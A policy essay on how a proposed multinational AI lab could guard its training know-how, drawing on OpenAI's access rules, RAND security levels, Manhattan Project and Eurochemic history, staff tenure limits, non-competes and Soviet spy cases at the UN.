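A multinational AI lab could give its members something similar by letting them use its models on sealed computers, without access to the weights or the training know-how. Unlike a centrifuge, though, a model produces answers, and someone who collects enough of them can train a smaller model to imitate it, a method called distillation. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on protecting weights, told AI Frontiers that nobody yet had a reliable way to put a model online and be sure that outsiders could not extract its secrets. Areva was also content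 to buy machines and sell enriched uranium, whereas some governments would join an AI lab mainly to learn how to train models themselves.

### Dividing up an AI project

The table shows one way to divide a training project into compartments. The insights in the last column are invented. A reinforcement-learning environment is a practice task, such as a broken program to repair, with software that scores the model's attempts so that training can reward the good ones.

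| Compartment | Who needs access | An insight short enough to memorise |
|---|---|---|
| Data: sources, filters and proportions | Data team; the few people who design the full run | The proportions of the 20 main sources |
| Architecture: how the network's parts connect | Architecture researchers; infrastructure engineers, in outline | One change to the layers that halves the computing cost |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | The team that builds them; auditors who check the scoring | The kind of task that taught the model to find its own mistakes |
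| Infrastructure: the code that runs thousands of chips | Infrastructure engineers | Why runs above a certain size kept crashing |
| Evaluation: tests and results | Evaluators, safety staff and the director | Which training stage produced a sudden gain |
| Weights | Automated systems, a few administrators and some safety researchers | Nothing useful |

Most of these insights fit in a sentence. If a data team rounds the proportions of 20 data sources to the nearest per cent, the recipe is about 40 digits, the length of four telephone numbers. A log would record that an engineer opened the file, as the job required, but not that the engineer memorised it. Restricting access by compartment therefore protects weights very well, because hardly anyone needs to read them, but it protects a short insight only from people who never had a reason to see it.

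Information would also leak between the divisions. Infrastructure engineers must know the size of the network to spread it across the chips, and could work out much of the architecture from that. An engineer trying to fix a failing training run may need to examine the data, the chips and the network's design together. The lab would therefore need a small group with access to nearly everything. If that group had ten people, each with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy, the chance that it included a spy would be about 1 per cent.

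Some mistakes can be found only by comparing what two compartments hold. If questions from the evaluators' tests are in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and its scores will be too high. Evaluators who can't see the data won't know. A program could compare the tests with the training data and report only the overlap, so that neither team had to read the other's files. It would not help with mistakes that nobody had thought to look for, which Oppenheimer's colloquium was good at catching.

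A lab could hold its own colloquium for the researchers who design and run training. Speakers could explain what worked and why, but leave out exact settings and the schedule of future runs. The audience would still learn valuable ideas, so the lab should admit only people who could plausibly spot an error. Groves and Oppenheimer admitted people by job title, which was simple but shut out technicians who might have noticed practical problems.

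### RAND's security levels and insiders

RAND designed its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) to protect model weights, so a lab could reach a high level and still lose its training know-how. A determined employee with access could probably defeat SL1 or SL2. SL3 should usually stop an insider acting without a major state's help. At SL4 and SL5, a lab has to assume that a capable state may recruit or plant its staff.

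According to AI Frontiers, SL5 would have to withstand an intelligence organisation with a thousand or more people. It might recruit agents at every level of the lab while its hackers attacked the network and others tampered with hardware on its way to the lab. One defence is two-person approval, which the US National Security Agency began to require for high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden copied a large number of its documents.

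Nevo says most work in an AI lab doesn't require direct access to the full model's weights, so SL5 would not mean putting everyone in a sealed building. The strictest rules would cover only the small groups that do need access. This makes SL5 look more practical, but it also means hundreds of people who know how to train the model could work under ordinary rules.

Nobody seems to have published a recent rating of individual labs. The Institute for Security and Technology judged that current best practice falls short of SL5, but that judgment is undated and covers the industry as a whole. It does not show whether any company has reached SL3, the more important threshold for ordinary insiders. Belfield thought none had in 2024.

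### Access rules at OpenAI

By the summer of 2025, OpenAI had begun to restrict what its staff could see. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, summarises a Financial Times report on a policy the company called "information tenting". OpenAI reduced the number of employees who could see work on algorithms and new products, and limited where they could discuss it. It also put fingerprint readers on doors and blocked its computers from connecting to the internet without approval.

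In November 2026 The Indian Express carried a Reuters story in which five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company had stored most of its code in a single shared repository. Anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Slack, a messaging service.

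OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository did not contain model weights or the critical details of its models. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Both accounts may be broadly true, since a company can restrict access to new projects while leaving years of older code open to all staff. The five people were anonymous, but OpenAI did not deny that the shared repository existed.

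Broad staff access also helps outside attackers. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, then reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked the firm and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks. An intruder with a stolen account can see whatever its owner can, but has to break separately into any compartment the owner can't enter.

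Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI companies care more about moving fast than about being secure. OpenAI has since put more effort into security, and one of Reuters's sources said it moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work in August. A multinational lab would face the same pressure to move fast if it were behind its rivals. Separating the code from the start would be easier than breaking up a shared repository that every team already depended on.

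### When AI agents do much of the research

AI agents can already write code, run experiments and report the results. If they did most of this work, fewer people would need to see each secret. On the earlier assumptions, cutting a team from 50 people to 10 would reduce the chance of a spy in it from about 5 per cent to 1 per cent. But each of the ten would supervise agents working on data, architecture and infrastructure at once, so a spy among them could learn far more. Fewer colleagues would also be there to notice odd behaviour, as Veerman did.

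An internal assistant that searches the lab's code, documents and messages creates a more immediate problem. OpenAI's shared repository was so dense that it may once have deterred thieves, but an agent can now search it quickly. The OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder allegedly used a staff AI tool to look up executives' travel plans. An assistant could also combine harmless-looking facts from several compartments into a secret that none of them contained. Combining knowledge this way is the benefit Szilard wanted, but it would also help a spy.

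A lab can reduce this risk by letting the assistant search only files that the person asking is allowed to open, and by logging questions as well as file access. These limits fail if the lab has trained the assistant on its internal documents, because the assistant's weights then contain secrets that file permissions don't protect. It would be safer to train a shared assistant only on material that every user may see, and to run separate assistants for the sensitive teams.

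Labs also need to limit what each AI agent can access. An agent that may read both the training data and the evaluators' tests can report overlap between them when no human team is allowed to see both, but anyone who can give it instructions might get it to reveal other things it has read. Labs need to protect agents' working records too. When engineers rescue a failing training run, much of what they learn stays in their heads, whereas an agent may leave a written account of every attempt, including the failures. A thief with those records could copy in minutes some of the knowledge that once took months of working beside the team to acquire.

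## How know-how returns to member states with staff

Member states will expect something in return for the staff they lend to a lab. Part of it will be know-how in training models, which staff will take home whatever the founding treaty says. This know-how is worth less to a member state if it could have found much of it in publications or worked it out for itself.

### What documents leave out

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy the TEA laser, a new gas laser first built in Quebec. Nobody succeeded using only written instructions, or with advice from a middleman who had never built one. Some failed even with help from an experienced and willing adviser.

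In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains one reason why lasers built from a circuit diagram failed. The builders naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a wire up to the laser's top electrode. The laser would not work because the long wire had too much inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current). Visitors to a working laboratory saw a complicated metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they could copy the frame without knowing why it mattered.

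Scientists can take decades to repeat a result if they have no contact with the people who first produced it. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Western scientists took twenty years to repeat it, partly because they lacked the Russians' tacit knowledge. The Russians hung the crystal on a thread that needed a trace of grease, and one of them applied it by running the thread across his nose. Western scientists also had reason to doubt the Russian figure until they had worked with the people who measured it.

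Nuclear weapons designers also depend on tacit knowledge, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which draws on designers' recollections and the history of nuclear programmes. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if design stopped and the designers taught no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb. In an article for The Independent, they write that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

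MacKenzie and Spinardi also point out that later programmes took longer than the first. Britain needed about five years from its decision in 1947 to its first test, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. This is weaker evidence than the designers' recollections, because building reactors and making plutonium would have taken Britain years even with perfect knowledge of the design. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the historian Michael Aaron Dennis lists many other things a weapons programme needs, including money, processing plants and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

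Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. The difference matters for an AI lab because a returning engineer can write down an unrecorded setting in a minute, but might need months to teach colleagues how to judge a failing training run.

### The French scientists in Montreal

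Britain and Canada ran the Montreal Laboratory together from the end of 1942, mainly to design nuclear reactors. Its staff included several scientists who had fled France. Until France fell in 1940, some of them had worked in Paris on plans for a reactor using heavy water, which slows neutrons so that ordinary uranium can sustain a chain reaction.

American officials distrusted the group while it was still in Cambridge, because only one of its six senior scientists was British and the French claimed patents on reactors. This distrust was one reason the group moved to Canada and not to the United States. It was also one reason the Americans then shared so little with the group that work had stopped by June 1943. In 1944 they agreed to help build a heavy-water reactor but still withheld the chemistry of plutonium. They would supply only some irradiated uranium, from which the group could work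 out the chemistry itself.

That task went to Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist who had spent the summer of 1942 in Chicago with Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium. According to Delime's *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys 1939-1945* (2022), Goldschmidt used what he had learned in Chicago to extract six milligrams of plutonium. His team then tested about 200 commercial solvents in search of a better process. The one he chose worked but was unsuitable for large-scale production. Because the Americans withheld their own process, Goldschmidt, a French citizen, gained experience in developing one.

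France founded its atomic energy commission, the CEA, in October 1945 and asked for the physicist Lew Kowarski, who had led the construction of Canada's first reactor, and the chemist Jules Guéron to return by January 1946. It was willing to let Goldschmidt stay longer, and Delime thinks that the head of the CEA, Frédéric Joliot, wanted the skills Goldschmidt would gain by finishing a pilot plutonium plant. But General Groves insisted that Goldschmidt leave. By Goldschmidt's account, Groves told him he could have stayed if he had promised to remain in North America for five years and cut his ties with the French government and its research bodies.

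Groves had hesitated for months before letting the French go. The longer they stayed, the more they would learn, but he could not control what they said once they left. The director of a multinational AI lab would have the same difficulty with any secondee whose government was about to start its own programme.

John Cockcroft, the British director in Montreal, was much more relaxed. He let Kowarski spend his last weeks in the laboratory's library, supposedly to reflect on what was secret, and remarked that Kowarski seemed to have an excellent memory. When Kowarski asked whether he could take notes home, Cockcroft forbade written documents but thought a few words in a pocket diary hardly counted. Guéron took home a school exercise book with more than a hundred pages on uranium chemistry and how radiation wears metals. In late January 1946, when Kowarski was about to return to France, Cockcroft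 sent him to inspect a British factory that made uranium metal, which Kowarski took as a gift to the French programme.

France's first reactor, ZOE, started up in December 1948, and Goldschmidt's team extracted its first plutonium in November 1949. Kowarski supervised the first French reactors before joining CERN, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lew Kowarski's Interview*. A historian of the laboratory told University Affairs (*Rediscovering a secret science lab*) that many British and French returnees played important roles in both civilian and military programmes.

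France would have learned some of this anyway. By 1940 the Paris group had chosen heavy water and applied for patents, and in August 1945 the US government published a general account of the Manhattan Project. Joliot's staff could probably have built a reactor without the returnees, though later and with more mistakes. The case that returnees made a difference is stronger for plutonium chemistry, because the United States did not publish its main industrial process until 1955, six years after Goldschmidt's team extracted its first plutonium. But France did not commit to a bomb until the second half of the 1950s, so Goldschmidt's return may have brought the French test of 1960 forward by much less than six years.

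### Chinese physicists at Dubna

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna opened in 1956 as the Soviet bloc's answer to CERN. China was a founding member and sent dozens of physicists over the next decade. They worked on particle physics and had no official access to Soviet bomb designs.

Wang Ganchang, who had earned his doctorate in Berlin in the 1930s, led a group at Dubna that discovered a new particle, the anti-sigma-minus hyperon. He returned to China at the end of 1960 and joined the bomb programme the next year, where he worked on the explosives experiments. Zhou Guangzhao, a younger theorist, spent about four years at Dubna and then joined the programme's theoretical group.

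A Soviet adviser had given Chinese officials a figure for the pressure inside an exploding bomb, which Chinese theorists repeatedly failed to reproduce. Chinese accounts credit Zhou with settling the dispute by showing from general principles that the figure could not be right. He relied on his ability, and perhaps on confidence gained from years among Soviet physicists, rather than on a secret brought back from Dubna.

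China gained several capable scientists with recent experience of large experiments, but it also had scientists trained elsewhere. Deng Jiaxian, who led the theoretical design, had a doctorate from Purdue University, and Qian Sanqiang, who helped to organise the programme, had trained in Paris. The Soviet government also gave China far more direct help than Dubna did, including equipment for a uranium enrichment plant, before it withdrew its advisers in 1960. China would very probably have built a bomb without Dubna, but nobody has shown how much this would have delayed its first test, which took place in October 1964.

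An open institute can strengthen a secret programme without leaking anything. Under the European proposals for an AI lab, most research would be open. An engineer who spent three years there testing models would learn how to run large experiments and find faults in the code, and could join a national project to train AI models soon after returning home.

### Eurochemic

Twelve European governments agreed in 1957 to set up Eurochemic, a company that would build a plant to recover uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. The company also had to train specialists for its members. The plant, at Mol in Belgium, ran from 1966 to 1974.

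Engineers and chemists from member states came to Mol to design, build and run the plant, and many later worked on fuel reprocessing in their own countries. West Germany opened a pilot plant at Karlsruhe in 1971, and Italy opened one at Saluggia about the same time. Both countries could draw on people who knew how to repair a pipe too radioactive to approach or find a leak behind a metre of concrete. France gained less because it had been running its own plant at Marcoule since 1958 and often taught the others.

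Eurochemic used the process that the United States had published in 1955, so Germany and Italy could have built their plants from the literature. But they would probably have had more leaks and repairs while they learned how to handle them. For a country with no plant of its own, sending staff to Mol for a few years cost less than making the same mistakes at home.

Training also created competitors for Eurochemic. By the early 1970s Europe had more reprocessing capacity than fuel to process, and the larger members preferred their national plants. Jean-Marc Wolff's history of the company (1996) describes how little interest they had in keeping it going. If an AI lab trained its members' engineers equally well, the members with the most computing power might lose interest in the lab once they could train good models at home.

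### What studies have measured

These cases show that returnees helped, but not by how much. For stolen information, the records of East Germany's spy service allow a rough measurement of the effect. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, 2020) uses the service's database of informants' reports from 1970 to 1989. It compares how much information the service received about each industry with how far that industry's productivity lagged behind that of its West German counterpart.

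East German industries that received more information from spies in West Germany caught up faster. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the average productivity gap between the two countries would have been 6.3 percentage points larger at the end of the Cold War. A small number of high-quality reports accounted for most of the gain, and industries already closer to West German standards gained the most. An AI lab should therefore worry more about a member state with good engineers and plenty of chips than about the one furthest behind.

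The study covers information from informants, so its estimate may be low for returning staff, who can answer questions that a stolen report leaves open. But the spy service chose what to steal, whereas a secondee learns whatever the work involves. Even with stolen plans, East Germany's microchip industry stayed years behind and could not make its most advanced chips in useful numbers.

For AI, the closest evidence is a Hoover Institution study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025), which traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those researchers stayed only a year.

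Going by these figures, a company can become a leading AI company mostly with people who have never worked abroad. But career records do not show what each person contributed, and ten returnees in the right jobs might matter more than a hundred recent graduates. Most of the American experience was at universities, so the study provides little evidence of what an engineer from a leading AI company would have added.

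Many researchers do not go home. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025. These people had chosen to build careers in America, so they are a poor guide to what secondees would do.

Training know-how also spreads when staff change companies. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept 67 per cent of its employees for at least two years and Anthropic kept 80 per cent. Many of those who leave join a competitor. A multinational lab that hired from these companies would start with some of their methods, and its own would spread in the same way unless it kept staff longer.

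Researchers sometimes rediscover a method without hiring anyone who knows it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not publish the details of its training. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and described its method. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model on a number puzzle, for about $30 of computing time. This was easier than copying the TEA laser from a paper, because code runs the same way on another laboratory's machines and a failed experiment on a small model costs little.

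The Berkeley result does not show that the same researchers could have trained R1. Large training runs have faults that small ones do not, and only a few companies can afford to practise on large runs. Know-how about large runs is probably the closest match in AI to the know-how needed for the laser, and a returning engineer who has it would probably save a member state the most time.

### Leaks and agreed transfers

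The three laboratories had quite different arrangements for what staff could take home. Eurochemic's members wanted their engineers to come back with new skills. At Dubna, members shared open research, although the Soviet Union may not have wanted to help China's bomb programme once the two countries had fallen out. In Montreal, the partners never agreed on what the French could use.

In December 1945 Cockcroft told Guéron and Kowarski he had every reason to believe they could apply what they had learned to their work in France. He withdrew this assurance at the end of January, saying he had been misinformed. Sir John Anderson, who oversaw the British project, wrote in February, after both men had left Canada, to remind them of their promise of secrecy. Groves had never accepted Cockcroft's view that this knowledge could be a fair return for France's contribution. In a passage of his memoir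 reproduced in Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion*, he complained that Hans Halban, the laboratory's first director, had leaked vital American information to Joliot on a visit to Paris in 1944.

A founding treaty can settle in advance much of how know-how returns to member states. Intelsat's 1971 agreements gave the organisation rights to inventions and technical information that arose from its contracts. Members could use them free of charge for Intelsat's own satellites and ground stations, and on fair terms for other purposes. Hughes, the American company that built Intelsat's fourth generation of satellites, gave part of the work to firms in Europe, Japan and Canada, whose engineers learned by doing it.

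The information did not give members everything they needed. When France and West Germany built their own communications satellite, Symphonie, they had no reliable rocket to launch it. The United States agreed to launch it only if the two countries used it for experiments and did not compete with Intelsat. Members of an AI lab could be in a similar position if they had a right to its training methods but depended on American chips.

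The ITER agreement of 2006 gives members a free licence to use knowledge that the project generates in their publicly funded fusion research, and they can license it for commercial use. A Korean engineer who returns from ITER with a better way to weld a vacuum vessel is therefore doing what the members intended. Separate rules cover knowledge that a member or company already had, and its owner can protect confidential parts.

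Forethought modelled its draft AI treaty on Intelsat, but Intelsat's distinction between uses would be hard to apply to training know-how. An engineer who learns how to stop a training run from failing while working on a medical model would still have that skill when working on a military one. An AI lab could more easily set rules by date, letting members use safety methods at once but training methods only after the lab had replaced the model they were for. Returning staff would still know the newer methods, but they and their governments would at least know which ones they were not supposed to use.

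### How much of a lead could returning staff remove?

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a multinational lab is 12 months ahead of a member state's own programme, with half of the lead due to know-how and half to greater computing power. If returning staff brought home everything the lab knew, the member state would still be 6 months behind because it would have less computing power.

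The two halves of the lead can be added in this way if progress depends on the number of chips a lab has multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. If this product grows tenfold each year, a 12-month lead is a tenfold advantage. An even split means the lab has about 3.2 times as many chips and uses them about 3.2 times as efficiently (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10). Returning staff can remove only the efficiency advantage.

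They also take time to move, build a team and get its software working. Meanwhile the lab keeps learning. If the lead is L months, the share due to know-how is k, and returnees become useful d months after they last saw the lab's work, the lead falls by at most

kL − d months,

or by nothing if d is larger than kL. This assumes that both programmes keep improving at the same pace. For a lead of 12 months:

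| Share of the lead due to know-how | Most the lab could lose with no delay | Most it could lose with a four-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 months | 0 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 2 months |
| 75% | 9 months | 5 months |

With an even split, a four-month delay removes two thirds of the possible loss, which gives the lab a reason to move people off its newest work some time before they leave. Real losses would usually be below these limits, since nobody knows everything and some methods may not work on the member's machines. But the limits apply at any one moment, not over the lab's whole life, so a steady flow of returnees could keep the member close behind for years.

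The even split is only a guess. The two parts are also hard to separate, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments and so learns faster. A member that received the know-how but not the chips might fall behind again within a year.

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months, down from about a year in its 2024 estimate. If a multinational lab were only four months ahead of the best open models, and half of that lead came from know-how, returning staff could reduce that lead by two months at most. Returnees who needed two months to get started would bring no useful advantage.

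Epoch's figure probably understates the lead in know-how. It measures the gap in what models can do, which a developer can narrow through distillation without learning how the closed model's makers trained it. Similarly, a state that downloads an open model gets the weights but often not the data recipe or training code. Still, a lab could expect to keep a 12-month lead only if it guarded its know-how much better than today's companies do or had far more computing power than anyone else.

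### Short secondments, long secondments and careers

The length of a posting affects what people learn and how many of them go home. Suppose 300 of a lab's posts involve training know-how, and the lab always fills them:

| Type of posting | People who leave each year | What they are likely to take |
|---|---|---|
| One-year secondment | 300 | Recent settings and recipes, and the names of people to ask |
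| Four-year secondment | 75 | The same, plus judgment from several large runs |
| Career averaging 15 years | 20 | The most judgment, but many go to companies or retire |

The 300 people in post gain a total of 300 years of experience each year, so in all three cases the leavers take 300 years of experience with them annually. But much of what an AI engineer learned five years ago is now useless. If only recipes from the last year still matter, short secondments send home by far the most useful information, even if each person learns very little in the first few months.

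Short visits can be enough when the missing knowledge is something a visitor can see, such as the position of a capacitor. They are less useful for teaching judgment. A secondee who stays for one year may see only one large run, and that run may go well. A member that wants people who can rescue a failing run should send them for three or four years, as China did with Zhou. A lab that wants to avoid teaching that skill should keep its longest postings for other work.

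Know-how returns most slowly through permanent staff, but some does return. According to the passage reproduced by Isegoria, the French in Montreal stayed in touch with former colleagues who had joined the Free French government in North Africa, and through them with Joliot in Paris. A career employee may keep talking to an old professor for twenty years, and may go home at the end of their career with a great deal to teach.

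What people do after they move can matter more than the secrets they bring. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014) studied Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States. American patents rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields, mainly because the émigrés attracted other researchers to those fields rather than because existing inventors became more productive. Goldschmidt had a similar opportunity in France, where he ran the CEA's chemistry department until 1960. A secondee who returns to a desk job in a ministry will pass on far less know-how than one who returns to lead a laboratory.

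Returning staff are also more useful to their home country if colleagues return with them. Kowarski, Guéron and Goldschmidt all left Montreal within a few weeks, and between them they knew how to design a reactor, test its materials and extract plutonium from its fuel. A multinational lab could stagger its secondments so that a data specialist, an infrastructure engineer and the person who ran the last big training job did not all return to the same country around the same time. A member state that had joined in order to start its own programme would ask for them to return together.

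## Rules for leaving staff and penalties for disclosure

Several international organisations limit how long anyone may stay. Long careers would seem to suit a secret lab better, because permanent employees take know-how home more slowly than secondees do.

### Seven years at the OPCW

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects chemical plants and checks that governments have destroyed their chemical weapons. The OPCW (2022) describes itself as a "non-career organisation", and a 1999 regulation normally limits its staff to seven years of service. According to *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023), the limit excludes support staff and covers nearly all professional staff except those in language services. A 2003 OPCW decision set the average turnover of staff under the limit at one seventh a year.

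The IAEA's tenure rules are more flexible. IRENA's *Staff Tenure Policy* (2021), a paper by the head of the International Renewable Energy Agency, quotes them in a comparison of tenure limits. IAEA professionals normally serve five years, and seven at most. But the Director General can offer another five years to someone whose function needs continuity, and can keep renewing that contract until retirement.

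Supporters of these limits argue that turnover opens posts to countries that hold few of them, brings in people with recent technical experience, and stops one country's nationals from settling into an office for decades. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has similar rules. According to the essay *Is This Any Way to Run an Organization?* (Shkolnikov 2026, first published around 2009), some of its member governments distrust career bureaucracies like the UN's, and others think the OSCE will one day be unnecessary.

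Shkolnikov worked with the OSCE for thirteen years under an exemption. He writes that staff with no government job to return to start looking for their next employer while they still have work to finish, and that they take their knowledge of what has already failed with them. Officials in countries that dislike the OSCE's advice stay in their jobs much longer and can wait for its people to leave. He also doubts that turnover gets rid of poor performers, because managers tend to do nothing when they know a bad employee will soon leave. This is one insider's opinion, without figures, but the OPCW has reached a similar view about lost expertise.

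In 2014 the OPCW began to rehire former inspectors for up to three years, after a gap of at least a year, if it could find no other qualified candidate. The OPCW (2023) conceded that its limit on length of service might hamper its work, and let the Director-General extend the service of up to ten people to a maximum of ten years. Some members blocked a wider right to rehire former staff because they feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions. Less than two years later the OPCW (2025) agreed to a version of this right for up to 20 people, who should normally have been away for three years. It will review the arrangement in 2027.

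The financial cost of shorter contracts seems to be small. IRENA's management estimated that keeping its professionals longer would save $4.2 million over ten years, out of $186.5 million, or a little over 2 per cent. Management was arguing for longer contracts, so it had no reason to underestimate the saving.

### Why a time limit sends more people home

When an OPCW inspector goes home, a member state gains someone who knows how to inspect a chemical plant, which mostly helps the treaty. An AI lab would send home people who know how to train its models. If it had 300 such staff, about 43 would leave each year under a seven-year limit on service, compared with 20 if careers averaged 15 years. Many of the 43 would be mid-career and looking for work.

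The limit also reduces national influence less than its supporters hope, because a government may keep the post when its citizen leaves, as the Soviet Union usually did when it rotated its citizens through the UN. If Shkolnikov is right about job-hunting, a limit even favours people on leave from a government, since only they already know where they will work next.

The IAEA's arrangement would probably suit an AI lab better. The lab could give long contracts to the few dozen people who run its largest training jobs, and five-year terms to most of the others. Member states would lobby for their own nationals to get the long contracts, so a candidate's home state should have no vote on that candidate's contract. Rehiring people after a gap makes less sense for an AI lab than for the OPCW. An engineer who spent three years in a national programme would have passed on the lab's knowledge, and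 might still feel loyal to the programme after returning.

### What a lab can ask of people who have left

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, bars staff from disclosing confidential information even after they leave. Staff also sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after their employment ends. Five years would be long enough for most AI training recipes, which go out of date much sooner. But if a former employee in another country discloses secrets, the lab can do little except withhold money or future jobs. Only a court there can fine or imprison the person, and only if local law makes the disclosure an offence.

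Withholding money works across borders and needs no court order, but employers can abuse it. OpenAI used to tell departing staff in its exit documents that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. It dropped the threat after Vox reported it in May 2024. A lab that withholds money from leavers should state in their contracts that they may always report a danger, or a breach of the founding treaty, to inspectors from the member states.

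A lab could also ask former staff to submit their articles and talks for review, as the CIA requires of its former officers. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that he had to hand over his earnings, although the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. Philip Agee, also a former officer, published his book in London. The United States revoked his passport in 1979 but never prosecuted him, and he went on writing.

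Travel rules depend even more on a government. A multinational lab could ask former staff to report trips to certain countries, but it could not stop them from going because it issues no passports. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. A multinational lab that did the same would need the host state's permission and would find it hard to recruit abroad.

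The European Union has a milder rule that an AI lab could copy. For two years after leaving, EU officials must tell their old institution before they take another job. The institution can forbid work that relates to what they did in their last three years there and conflicts with its interests. If a retired official breaks the rules, it can also withhold part of their pension. Most AI engineers are decades away from a pension, so the lab would do better to hold back part of their salary for two years and keep it if they broke the rule.

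### Non-competes and garden leave at AI companies

Hausenloy and colleagues propose non-compete clauses for MAGIC's former scientists but do not say which courts would enforce them, and the law varies widely between jurisdictions. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce nearly all non-competes between employers and employees, and since January 2024 this has applied regardless of where the employee signed. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide, but a Texas court struck down the rule in August 2024 and the commission dropped its appeal a year later. China allows them for up to two years if the employer pays compensation.

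Companies in California rely on trade-secret law instead. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files before a move to OpenAI, and won a temporary order barring him from working on generative AI there. A company needs evidence that someone took something to get an order like this, and it would usually have none against an engineer who leaves with only what they remember.

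British courts enforce a non-compete if they think it reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed non-competes of up to a year on some staff in Britain while continuing to pay them. A related method is garden leave, in which people who have resigned stay on the payroll but do no work. Former employees complained that a year is a very long time in AI, which is also why an employer would want it. An engineer who left a multinational lab in London for a company in San Francisco could still largely ignore a non-compete, because a Californian court would not enforce it and an English court would have little power over someone who had moved away and owned nothing in Britain.

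A paid waiting period is easier to enforce, since the lab can stop paying anyone who breaks it. If a lab has a 12-month lead and its leavers need four months to become useful to a rival, a two-month wait would protect the lead if half of it came from know-how. The wait would have to last five months if three quarters did. Paying 43 leavers a year for six months each, at the average of €500,000 a year that Juijn and colleagues budgeted, would cost about €11 million a year, or less than 1 per cent of the payroll for 3,000 staff.

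Financial incentives work least well on secondees, because their government can make up whatever they lose. The lab would need a promise from that government, for example that it will not assign a returning engineer to a competing training project for a year. When General Groves tried to keep Bertrand Goldschmidt's knowledge of plutonium chemistry from France, he asked for a promise from Goldschmidt rather than from the French government, which wanted his skills.

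Only the home state can enforce such a promise, and that state would gain by breaking it. The lab could require both the government and the engineer to report the engineer's job each year, and refuse new secondees from a member that did not comply. But the lab could not detect an engineer with a harmless job title who was advising the national training team by phone.

### Soviet spies on the UN staff

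An international organisation can dismiss a spy but cannot imprison one. A state, usually the host, has to prosecute. Functional immunity may hinder the prosecution, although it covers only official acts. Under the UN's 1946 convention on immunities, the Secretary-General can waive an official's immunity, and must do so where it would obstruct justice and a waiver would not harm the UN.

An American court applied a similar limit to Valentin Gubitchev, a Soviet engineer working on the construction of the UN's New York headquarters. The FBI arrested him in March 1949 with Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst who was carrying extracts from FBI files. Gubitchev claimed diplomatic immunity because he had entered the country on a diplomatic passport. The court held that he had come to work for the UN and that spying was not part of that work. A jury convicted him in March 1950. The judge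 sentenced him to 15 years. At the government's request, the judge then suspended the sentence on condition that he leave the country, and Gubitchev sailed within two weeks.

In May 1978 the FBI arrested two Soviet members of the UN Secretariat, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, in New Jersey, where they had been collecting naval documents from an American officer who was secretly working with the FBI. A third man, who belonged to the Soviet mission, had diplomatic immunity and went home. Enger and Chernyayev did not have immunity, and a judge sentenced each to 50 years in prison. In April 1979 the United States exchanged them for five Soviet dissidents.

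Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet physicist at the UN, left even sooner. The FBI arrested him in August 1986 as he bought documents about a jet engine from a student who was helping the agency. A week later the KGB arrested Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist in Moscow. The Soviet Union released Daniloff at the end of September, and the next day Zakharov pleaded no contest and left the United States, 38 days after his arrest. The Soviet Union also agreed to free the dissident Yuri Orlov. American officials denied that they had traded Zakharov for Daniloff, but the timing makes that hard to believe.

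Immunity did not protect any of the four from conviction, but none served more than a small part of a long sentence. The threat of prison is therefore likely to deter an engineer who sells secrets for money more than one whose government can arrest a foreigner for a prisoner swap, though expelling a spy still ends their access.

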